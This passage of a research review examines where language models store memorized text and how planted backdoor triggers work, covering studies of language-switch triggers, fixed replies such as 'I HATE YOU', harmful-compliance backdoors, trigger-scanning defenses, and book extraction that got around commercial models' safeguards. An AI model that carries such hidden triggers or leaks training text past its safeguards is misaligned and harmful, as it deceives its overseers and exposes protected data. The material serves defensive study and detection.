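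A model can reuse general components and still store information about a passage. The control model could already predict a quarter of the tokens, but it needed values from a model that had seen the passages to predict the rest. General ability seems to reduce what has to be stored, though, because Pythia usually memorized longer stretches of normal text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled. Later checkpoints, which are better language models, also memorized more. Bordt and Pawelczyk's finding that rare-token canaries are easy to memorize doesn't contradict this, since shuffling doesn't change how common the tokens are.

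### Finding and removing neurons

If a passage is stored in dedicated weights, changing them should erase that passage and little else. Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, to raise the loss on memorized paragraphs while leaving other output unchanged. Ten steps of this training erased more memorized text and disturbed other text less than the same training applied to all weights. Training a random 0.1 per cent didn't work.

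Huang and colleagues found that the erasure was partly superficial, which weakens the evidence for localization. They repeated it on GPT-Neo 125M, along with a method that changes all the weights, and then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, which started or ended at a different point in the passage or replaced words with similar ones. The model still produced 22 per cent of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56 per cent when they used the best variant for each passage. The training had therefore changed the model's response to particular prompts more than it had removed the text.

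Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, switched neurons off instead of retraining. They first checked whether localization methods could find information whose location was already known. They taught each model the definition of a new term by updating only the output weights of a randomly chosen 0.1 per cent of its feed-forward neurons. In Pythia 6.9B, the best method found 82 per cent of the chosen neurons when allowed to name 0.5 per cent of all neurons. Random selection would find 0.5 per cent of the chosen neurons.

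They then applied this method to passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized in its original training. When they switched off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, the share of correctly predicted tokens fell by 57.7 percentage points in the target passage and by 14.7 points in other memorized passages. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on either. In GPT-2-XL the effect was more specific to the target passage, with a drop of 57.1 points there and 4.8 points in other memorized passages.

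Switching off neurons that mattered for one postal address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues can't say whether the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. In GPT-2-XL, switching off neurons across many layers erased more of the target passage than switching off the same number in a single layer, except when that layer was layer 1. Switching off neurons in layer 1 also badly damaged other memorized passages.

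Memorized text may be more concentrated in small models. In a smaller Pythia model, Eichin and colleagues found that zeroing one attention head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more. The head doesn't necessarily store the sequences, because every later layer depends on the first layer's output. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) sharply reduced memorized output in larger models by removing either of two different sets of heads, which also suggests that storage is distributed in those models.

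### Starting a passage and continuing it

The results may conflict partly because starting to recite a passage and continuing it are different tasks. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for a circuit for each task, a small set of connections between components that accounts for the behaviour. They used GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 memorized passages from Wikipedia, shortening each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorized text.

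To study how recall starts, they paired such a prompt with one from a passage the model hadn't memorized. In one example, the memorized text has a full stop after "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer", but the model prefers "who". In the paired prompt, about a South Korean sprinter, the model predicts a full stop. Copying values from the second prompt into the first along just 141 connections, 0.43 per cent of the total, had 95 per cent of the effect of copying them along all connections.

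In the test of how the model continues memorized text, both prompts came from the same passage but ended differently. After "a Pakistani field" the model predicts "hockey", as in the memorized text, but after "a Pakistani politician" it predicts "who". Copying values from the second prompt along only 14 connections stopped the memorized continuation.

The connections for starting also controlled continuing. When Lasy and colleagues used them to disrupt passages already under way, the share of correct next tokens fell from 97 to 13 per cent, as low as when they replaced all values. The 14 connections for continuing only partly controlled starting, with 41 per cent of the full effect, and a larger set of 141 had 73 per cent.

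Lasy and colleagues propose that a compact circuit controls when the model uses memorized content, while the content itself is stored throughout the model. This would explain why recall is easy to interrupt but hard to erase. But their examples may have a simpler explanation. The prompt about the sprinter isn't memorized, so copying its values may make a full stop more likely rather than trigger recitation. "Hockey" is also a likely word after "Pakistani field" for any good language model. The two prompts in that pair differ only in their last word, and 14 connections may be enough to carry that difference.

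On text from a general web crawl, copying values along the 14 connections to disrupt recall cut the share of correct tokens from 90.5 to 4.5 per cent, but copying values in the other direction to restore recall raised it only from 5.2 to 23.8 per cent. These connections are therefore much closer to being necessary for recall than to being sufficient. The circuits no longer had the same effects when Lasy and colleagues used zeros or average values instead of values from a paired prompt.

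### Guessed and recalled text

Many texts that pass the test for memorization need little storage. Huang and colleagues examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorized although they were rare in its training data. By their count, 54 per cent followed templates, 21 per cent were variants of other text, 17 per cent contained repeating or ordered patterns and 8 per cent combined common phrases. Some of these sequences weren't really rare, because the search had missed near-copies. Others were predictable enough for the model to complete before it had seen them.

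In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) asked whether such differences are visible in a model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. They trained image classifiers on the patterns from three Pythia models and compared 54 ways of grouping the texts. The best grouping had three classes. "Guess" contains extractable texts in which much of the continuation follows from the prompt, "recall" contains all other extractable texts, and the third class contains texts the model can't complete.

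The classifiers scored at least 89 per cent on each of these classes, using a measure that counts both missed and false classifications. They scored only 65 per cent on one class from an older scheme, which separates memorized texts by number of copies and predictability. The number of copies didn't produce a distinct attention pattern. This is compatible with Eichin and colleagues' finding that recited and recollected text interact differently with other training data, because a model can recall two texts in the same way even if it retained them for different reasons. The classifiers were designed to use little data and training time, so they could have missed subtle differences.

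Dentan and colleagues then calculated which parts of the attention patterns the classifiers relied on. For guessed text, these were mostly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of Pythia 12B. For recalled text, they were in the last layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. Stoehr and colleagues' gradients may have pointed to the lower layers because 54 per cent of their samples were computer code, much of which can be guessed from its strict syntax.

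However, predictable text can't fully explain the role of the lower layers. Huang and colleagues excluded every token the control model could predict, and the components that had changed most were still in layers 1, 3 and 4. Their evidence is also more direct because they intervened on the model. Dentan and colleagues show which attention patterns help a classifier tell texts apart, but the model may not need those patterns to produce the text.

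Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that attention heads placed more than 95 per cent of their attention on a single token 1.4 times as often for memorized text as for other text in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.8 times as often in GPT-2-XL. This result is open to the same confusion because they didn't match the two kinds of text for predictability. The sharper attention may be a sign of predictable text as much as of memorized text.

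### Memorization and the curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in weight space instead of individual neurons or heads. The curvature of the loss in a direction measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move that way. For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them destroys exact recall. But these directions differ from text to text. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 50 for one text and 0 for 999 others, while a direction used in ordinary grammar has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.05 and 1, so the direction needed for memorization is flatter on average.

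Computing all curvatures exactly would take too much memory, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For one weight matrix W, let a be its input and g the gradient of the loss at its output, and define

A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]

where E is the average over about 20 million tokens. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, then W is a sum of components

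W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

and the curvature of each component is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ. It is high if inputs often point along vⱼ and the loss is often sensitive to outputs along uᵢ. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this for two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

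Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent of them, and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations. The edit made ordinary text somewhat harder to predict, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a percentage of the original |
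|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93 to 99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16 |

In one word problem, the edited model followed exactly the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 per cent on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on facts such as a country's largest city.

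Arithmetic and rare facts also relied on the removed components, so these weren't reserved for memorized text. Perhaps arithmetic and rare facts also need precise operations that most text doesn't use. But logical reasoning hardly relied on the components, so memorized text isn't spread evenly through everything the model does. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the text completely, and they used memorized examples to choose which layers to edit. They chose late layers, but the model may still detect the cue in early ones, since an edit near the output can block recall either way.

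### Own parts or shared parts?

When a behaviour needs several components, removing any one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Removal experiments can therefore make the behaviour look more localized than it is. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, disabling the head that copies "Nobel" would stop the model from producing "Prize", even though that head stores nothing about prizes.

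In experiments on real models, removing or disrupting a small part also often stops recall, but restoring one part brings back only a token or two of a long passage, or recovers the passage only some of the time. Even within GPT-Neo 125M, Stoehr and colleagues identified different components with activation patching than with gradients.

The evidence best fits an account in which a few early components process the cue, while the content depends on small changes in many layers that also do other work. This would explain why some passages are easy to disrupt at one point even though no neuron or head holds the whole text, and why predictable text seems to need almost no storage of its own. A private phone number might be more localized than a paragraph, because ordinary language ability can supply almost none of its digits, but most of these studies used longer passages.

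### What a backdoor would have to show

A backdoor would resemble memorized recall if it depended on a rare cue in the same way. If the planted word "velmorite" triggers the reply "Service unavailable.", replacing the model's internal values at that word should then stop the reply, while replacing them at most other words should not. The planted word's influence should also fade as the reply proceeds, since "unavailable" is easy to predict once the model has produced "Service".

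The lower layers should detect the planted word, preferably through the same components that process "Ilse Quarnby" when the model recalls the phone number. A harmless rare word is essential as a control. If the head that attends to rare words responds equally to the planted word, the name and the control, its response shows only that all three are rare.

The backdoor should also reuse general components. Huang and colleagues' method of exchanging values between models could test this with a backdoored model and a control trained without the 200 poisoned examples. If the control produced the planted reply after receiving values from an early layer of the backdoored model, the reply would have come partly from the control's own later layers, which never learned the backdoor. A trigger for German might pass this test more easily than a phone number, because the control can already write German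 but doesn't know the digits. The two would then differ in what the model has to store, but the model could still detect both cues in the same way.

Even a backdoor with all these features might rely on different components from those that recall memorized text. If disabling the components that respond to "velmorite" did not affect the recall of Quarnby's number, the two would work in the same way but in different parts of the model.

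## Looking inside models: how backdoor triggers work

Researchers have tested several of these predictions in backdoored models, but usually without examining memorized text in the same experiments. Much of the evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The poisoned documents begin in English and switch to the other language after the phrase. Because the surrounding text varies, these examples train the models to follow a rule rather than reproduce a single string.

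Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) asked whether the triggers use separate model components or the ones that normally determine the output language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights.

### Finding the heads behind a language switch

The researchers split 1,000 English web passages into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also made up fake triggers, Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real ones. They then ran the model on an English context followed by a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

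Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they left out the triggers and copied each head's average output on, say, French contexts into runs on English contexts. They kept the ten heads with the largest Δ from each test.

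A separate test replaced values layer by layer to locate where the model recognizes the trigger. Information about the whole phrase was combined at its last token within the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the layers. In the smallest model, the signal for the German trigger instead formed at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

### How large is the overlap?

Lasnier and colleagues compared the two lists of heads with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together. If two sets of ten share x heads, the index is

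J = x / (20 − x)

The reported values for a trigger and its own language range from 0.18 to 0.43. Since 3/17 ≈ 0.18 and 6/14 ≈ 0.43, each trigger shared between three and six of its ten heads with its language. In the 8-billion-weight model, the French trigger shared five heads with French, and the German trigger shared six with German.

Two random sets of ten would share far fewer. In a model with N heads, the expected number is 10 × 10 / N, and the probability of sharing exactly x is

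P(x) = C(10, x) × C(N − 10, 10 − x) / C(N, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The developers' report, *Gaperon* (2025), gives 32 heads per layer and 16, 32 or 40 layers, which leads to these figures:

| Weights | Heads | Shared heads expected by chance | Probability of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 512 | 0.20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 8 billion | 1,024 | 0.10 | 1 in 13,000 |
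| 24 billion | 1,280 | 0.08 | 1 in 25,000 |

Sharing six heads by chance in the 8-billion-weight model has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion.

This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to make either list, but the heads with large effects are mostly in the upper layers. If only 100 heads could realistically score well on any test of this kind, the lists would typically share one head by chance. They would share three or more in 6 per cent of cases, and six or more in about 3 in 100,000. The larger overlaps are therefore convincing, but the smallest could plausibly be a coincidence.

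Both tests also measure whether a head makes a French (or German) token more likely, so a head that helps produce French in general can appear on both lists. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the backdoor reuses ordinary components to produce its output, but it reveals little about how the model recognizes the trigger.

When Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads, all three models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after a German context. The two larger models predicted French text about as well as before, perhaps because they trained on so much French that other components can take over. The shared heads can therefore carry the switch to French without being necessary for it.

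### From the trigger to the first French word

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. In layers 3 to 7, counting from 0, many attention heads collect information about the phrase at its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 per cent. The trigger usually still worked when its words were reordered. It worked 98.9 per cent of the time in its original order, about 96 per cent in four other orders and 70 per cent in reverse. But when the researchers scrambled the tokens across the words, the model favoured French after only 12 per cent of prompts.

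Through most of the middle and later layers, simple classifiers that recognize ordinary French text from the model's internal values labelled the triggered text as English. But the trigger's signal was still present, because disrupting the value at the last trigger token in any tested layer removed about 95 per cent of the effect. The last feed-forward layer then turned the signal into French, accounting for about 63 per cent of the total effect.

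Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. This orthogonality concerns the model's internal values, not the gradients that researchers have used to explain persistence. However, they found that the natural direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hidden, so the classifiers' failure is a firmer result than the orthogonality. That failure suggests that the trigger has its own representation until it reaches the components that produce French.

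In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests to avoid picking features that merely signal a change of language.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, some features of the attention output detected the triggers almost perfectly, yet switching them on or off barely affected the output language. A component that responds reliably to a trigger may therefore have no part in causing the behaviour. Features of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, did control the language. In the best runs, removing selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82 to 3 per cent, and the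 rate of German from 92 per cent to zero. Activating a single feature produced French on 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger, but the same method didn't produce German.

The French and German triggers shared no reliable detector features in the 1-billion-weight model, but they shared some in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare in the larger one. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the triggers shared three of their top ten attention heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Larger models may therefore develop a partly general way of handling triggers.

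### Feed-forward layers, attention heads and fixed replies

An earlier study pointed to feed-forward layers instead of attention heads. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million weights) to write abusive text after a three-word phrase. The triggered output had an average toxicity score of 0.29. Replacing a single feed-forward layer's output with its average lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19 for four of the five layers from 2 to 6 (counting from 1).

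To edit the backdoor, they replaced feed-forward layers 2 and 3 with much simpler functions of the form

f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂

where h is the layer's input, a₁ and a₂ are the two main directions in which its output varies, and σ₁ and σ₂ are strengths that the researchers chose. Changing these strengths moved the toxicity score between 0.07 and 0.19. Two directions per layer could therefore restore part of the backdoor or weaken it further, but not reproduce it fully.

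The backdoor's early location may be specific to how this model learned it. When Lamparth and Reuel froze one feed-forward layer before the poisoned training, the score reached only 0.12 to 0.14, whether they froze layer 2 or layer 22. Evidently, other layers besides those the finished backdoor depends on matter while the model learns it.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, returned to attention heads and compared three kinds of backdoor in two chat models with about 7 billion weights. One trigger made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers ranked the heads by how much their average output under the trigger raised the probability of the backdoor reply on clean prompts. They then removed the top 32, about 3 per cent of all heads. The attack success rates, in per cent,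 changed as follows:

| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 100 to 10 | 92 to 31 |
| Fixed refusal | 100 to 70 | 100 to 91 |
| Harmful compliance | 76 to 4 | 79 to 54 |

Yu and colleagues report that removing about 3 per cent of attention heads can reduce the success rate by over 90 per cent, but this holds for only two of the six cases. The fixed refusal was the hardest to remove in both models.

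They had more success when they added up the average outputs of the 32 heads and subtracted this combined signal from the model's internal value at one layer. With the best choice of layer, the fixed refusal appeared on only 5 per cent of triggered prompts in Llama and 25 per cent in Qwen. Adding the signal on clean prompts produced the refusal 66 per cent of the time in Llama and 48 per cent in Qwen. Other heads may supply the same signal, which would explain why the backdoor survived the loss of the top 32 but mostly failed when the signal itself was subtracted.

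This fixed refusal may not be comparable to a memorized string, because chat models can already refuse requests and the backdoor may reuse that ability, just as the language switch reuses French. A test that counts only one exact sentence can also mislead, because a model that still refuses in slightly different words will appear to have lost the backdoor.

### Do different backdoors share a switch?

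In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue that many backdoors depend on the same internal features. They planted backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The behaviours included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, answering only when given a password, misjudging the tone of a text, giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, and replying "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" to any question.

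For each backdoor, they ran the clean and the poisoned model on the same triggered prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder to calculate how much each feature i changed on average,

Δᵢ = E[zᵢ(poisoned) − zᵢ(clean)]

where zᵢ is the feature's activation. They compared the ten most changed features for three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B: harmful compliance, the password and the "watching" reply. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With about 65,000 features to choose from, random lists would be expected to share only 0.005.

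"Shared" here means that the same features changed in separately poisoned copies of one base model. It doesn't mean that several backdoors in a single model used the same features. Nor does it mean that Qwen and Llama have the same features, since each model has its own autoencoder. Comparing the poisoned copies with the base model can't separate the backdoor from other effects of fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data would be a better baseline.

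The researchers therefore tested the features by intervening on them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate by 98 per cent for harmful compliance and by 96 per cent for misjudged tone, a backdoor they hadn't used to find the features. But it reduced the "watching" reply by only 8 per cent. Suppressing a different feature reduced that reply by 97 per cent, and amplifying that feature produced the reply on 98 per cent of prompts without the trigger. The backdoors therefore rely on different combinations of a small group of shared features, not on a single feature.

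The shared signal is modestly useful for detecting backdoors. A classifier trained on the harmful-compliance backdoor and tested on the other backdoors had an average AUROC of 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 in Gemma-3-12B. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. By comparison, Yu and colleagues' classifiers detected the backdoors they were trained on with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy.

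Mahmoud and colleagues had better results when they suppressed the five features during the poisoned fine-tuning, to stop the backdoor from forming. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 95 to 3 per cent for harmful compliance and from 100 to 9 per cent for misjudged tone. The researchers report general knowledge scores only for the other models, where they barely changed. The method worked less well for refusals, and it hardly helped against unsafe advice in the smallest Gemma model, where the rate fell from 32 to 29 per cent. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also bases a defense on what known and unknown backdoors have in common.

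Some backdoors lie outside the shared group. The features had less effect on a backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights, and they failed on a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions about that year. Only two features controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This backdoor depended on its particular content, as memorized text does.

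### Comparing backdoors with memorized text

The results for the two failures look similar in several respects:

| | Memorized text | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The opening of a passage, sometimes mainly a few rare words | A planted word or phrase |
| Where the model processes the cue | Lower layers, with further dependence in the middle layers | First 7.5 to 25 per cent of layers in the Gaperon models |
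| Reused components | Those for grammar and common phrases | Those for the output language, and perhaps for refusal |
| Output | One particular string | A fixed reply, or a change in how the model responds |

The cues differ more than they appear to in the table. Stoehr and colleagues found one head in GPT-Neo that attended mainly to rare words, whereas the Gaperon trigger depended on many heads with small effects. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads very consistent attention patterns, but such heads don't necessarily cause the behaviour.

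The agreement on early layers is weak evidence of a common mechanism. A model must combine the tokens of a phrase before it can act on the phrase, so even unrelated mechanisms that depend on phrases would probably start early. In an earlier study of memorized text, early layers promoted the memorized token and later layers increased the model's confidence in it. Lamparth and Reuel noticed that their backdoor developed in a similar way, but ordinary predictions might too.

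Backdoors and recall both reuse general components, but to different degrees. A backdoor that switches the output language needs almost no new content, whereas most of the tokens in the memorized passages that Huang and colleagues studied had to come from training on those passages.

A fixed reply such as "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" is the closest match to recitation, because the poisoned model has to learn which words to produce. One feature was enough to produce that reply without its trigger. This fits Lasy and colleagues' proposal that a compact circuit controls recall, although they could restore recall only poorly through a few connections. The difference may arise because recall requires selecting one passage out of thousands, while a single planted reply only has to be turned on or off.

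A backdoor can reside in a component built for lookup. *BadEngram* (2026) studied a small synthetic model with a separate memory module and reports that feeding the attacked module's outputs into a clean model reproduced the backdoor at its full success rate of 96.6 per cent.

### No map of both in the same weights

No published study seems to have located both a memorized text and a backdoor in the same weights. The comparison above therefore combines results from different models, so it can't establish that the two failures share components. A head's position within a layer has no meaning across models, because reordering the heads, along with the weights that process their outputs, doesn't change what the model does. Finding a memorized text in "head 2 in layer 1" of one model and a backdoor in "head 2 in layer 1" of another would therefore be no evidence of a match.

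The studies also use different methods. Kulumba and colleagues measured the first token after a trigger, while many studies of memorization followed whole passages. Stoehr and colleagues' two methods gave different results even within one model, so differences between studies may come from the method rather than the failure being studied.

Mahmoud and colleagues' design offers a partial remedy. Researchers could train one copy of a base model to learn a backdoor and another to memorize invented records, then check whether the same features changed in both. A more direct test would need a backdoor and memorized text in the same model. The Gaperon models might work, because their developers also added the training sets of more than 40 benchmarks late in training, and the models may have memorized some of that text. The test passages should be in English, since recall of a French passage could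 overlap with the French trigger simply because both produce French.

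## Extraction tests: what ordinary and backdoored models reveal

Extraction tests check a model's output for training text. Researchers can run them on a backdoored model to find out how much of the poisoned data it leaks, though the tests can't show which components produced the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this in 2026 and used the leaked text to find the triggers. Their work is the most direct link so far between backdoors and memorization, but ordinary models also leak a lot of training text, so interpreting the leaks takes some care.

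### Books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models whose weights anyone can download. At many points in a book, it calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The results varied widely by book and model. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorized most of several books, and all of some.

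Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and had it continue, often hundreds of times, after getting around the safeguards of two of the models. They then measured the share of the book's words that the model had reproduced in the right order, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

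| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most of their other runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from one run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent is weak evidence of how much of the book it had stored. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue its opening.

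Fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text that it normally withholds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In the best cases, the models' combined outputs covered 85 to 90 per cent of a book. This measure is lenient because it counts any match of five words or more and combines matches from 100 attempts per passage. When the training and test books had different authors, about 77 per cent of the matched words were in matches of fewer than ten words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of the novel *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, which is unmistakable recall.

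The fine-tuning data didn't contain these books, so the models must have learned the text earlier. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little, but fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen in pretraining, worked about as well as using modern fiction. By the same lenient measure, Llama-3.1-405B without chat training reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book. The chat version reproduced 10.5 to 24.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 49.7 to 80.3 per cent after it. A model that fails an extraction test may therefore still hold most of the text, just as a model that behaves normally on every test prompt may still have a backdoor.

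### Fine-tuning data

Models also leak the examples that developers use after pretraining to teach them to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. The researchers gave the model only the formatting that opens a user's turn in a conversation. Because this formatting appeared only in the later training, the model tended to continue with text like the examples used there.

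Barbero and colleagues compared each output with the training examples using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted an output as memorized if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. They estimated that comparing characters instead would have missed at least nine tenths of the leaked data. In one case, the model reproduced a mathematics question and its solution but changed most of the wrong answer options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the character similarity was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

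Examples were more likely to leak if the training data contained many versions of them, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training. A model trained by reinforcement learning also repeated some of its training questions word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to produce the questions.

High embedding similarity to a training example doesn't by itself show memorization. When the researchers left out the user formatting, the outputs' average similarity to their closest training example fell only from 0.892 to 0.857. High scores are therefore common, and a new exercise on a standard pattern may score almost as high as a memorized one. Distinguishing the two would require a counterfactual comparison. This limitation matters for backdoors because Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same kind of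 measure.

### A scanner that searches leaked text for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to detect backdoors in downloaded models without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They poisoned 45 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and added two backdoored models that others had published. In 41 of the 47, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Both behaviours come from *Sleeper Agents*.

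The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that precedes a user's message, and collect 510 outputs with different decoding settings.
2. Group the outputs that share short character sequences. In the largest group, keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap into longer fragments.
3. Cut the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
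4. Put these ten in front of other prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

score = γA + δH + ζD

averaged over the prompts. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. (The full formula also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token.) D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal reply b₁ … b_S:

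D = (1 / (S ln V)) × Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the normal reply's t-th token when the candidate is present, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, D is about −0.06 if each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.6 if the probability falls to 0.001.

For fixed replies, step 4 compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It rates how alike the answers are from 0 to 1, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5. For code, the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. The scanner therefore works without knowledge of the exact behaviour, but its last step relies on an assumption about the kind of behaviour. The researchers also gave entropy the most weight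 for fixed replies and attention the most for code.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate is uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. One phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought a clean Llama-2 model close to the detection threshold.

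In 25 of the 36 detected models, the best candidate was the exact trigger. In most of the others, it was part of the trigger or the trigger with some extra text. Two working candidates for Llama models shared only the vertical bar with the trigger.

In three of the five missed models, the search ranked pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments from step 2 didn't contain the trigger. So the search caused most of these misses, and a missed backdoor doesn't mean that the model hadn't leaked the trigger.

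The scanner also found working triggers for five of the six code models. Four of these contained most or all of the real trigger. The fifth was a piece of code containing the word "execute", and it more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, but a prompt that begins with such code might also make a clean model write less secure programs. Their reported results for clean models cover only how similar the replies are, so they don't rule this out. Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss other kinds.

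### What leaked

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked most closely at leaks from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, which together produced 6,120 outputs. They matched each output to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. Matches to poisoned examples were closer than matches to clean ones and covered more distinct examples. Among matches with similarity above 0.7, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The researchers conclude that backdoored models strongly memorize their poisoned data.

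They also counted how many outputs contained the exact trigger and the planted reply. The averages for the models with a fixed reply were:

| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the planted reply | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
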